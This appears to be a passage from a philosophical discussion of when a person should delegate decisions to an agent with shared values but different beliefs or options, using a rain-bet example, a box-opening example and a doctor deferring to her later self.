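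Delegating a limited range of decisions is much easier to justify. In one of their examples, a woman gives rain a credence of 0.5 and must accept or refuse a bet on it. The agent shares her utilities and gives rain a credence of 0.6 whenever it will rain and 0.4 whenever it won't. Whatever the odds, she does at least as well by letting the agent choose. Yet the agent is too cautious. If a bet cost 0.9 and paid 1 if it rained, the agent would refuse it even when rain was coming, whereas she would accept it if she knew the agent's credence was 0.6.

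An agent may also have better options. In another example, Alice can open any of three boxes that she comes across, while Bob can also open two others that never contain a loss. They have the same beliefs and values, and each opens a box only if its expected payoff isn't negative. If every box Bob can open is equally likely to come up, a randomly chosen box is worth about 0.67 to Alice and 1.9 to Bob. She should therefore let him act for her even if he keeps 1 for himself. But Herrmann and colleagues point out that having more options can also make a misaligned agent worse, because some of them may be very bad for her.

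The distinction between all decisions and a few also applies when the doctor leaves a choice to her later self. She can leave one question open, such as whether to stay in the town after two years, even if she doesn't expect to agree with that self about everything.
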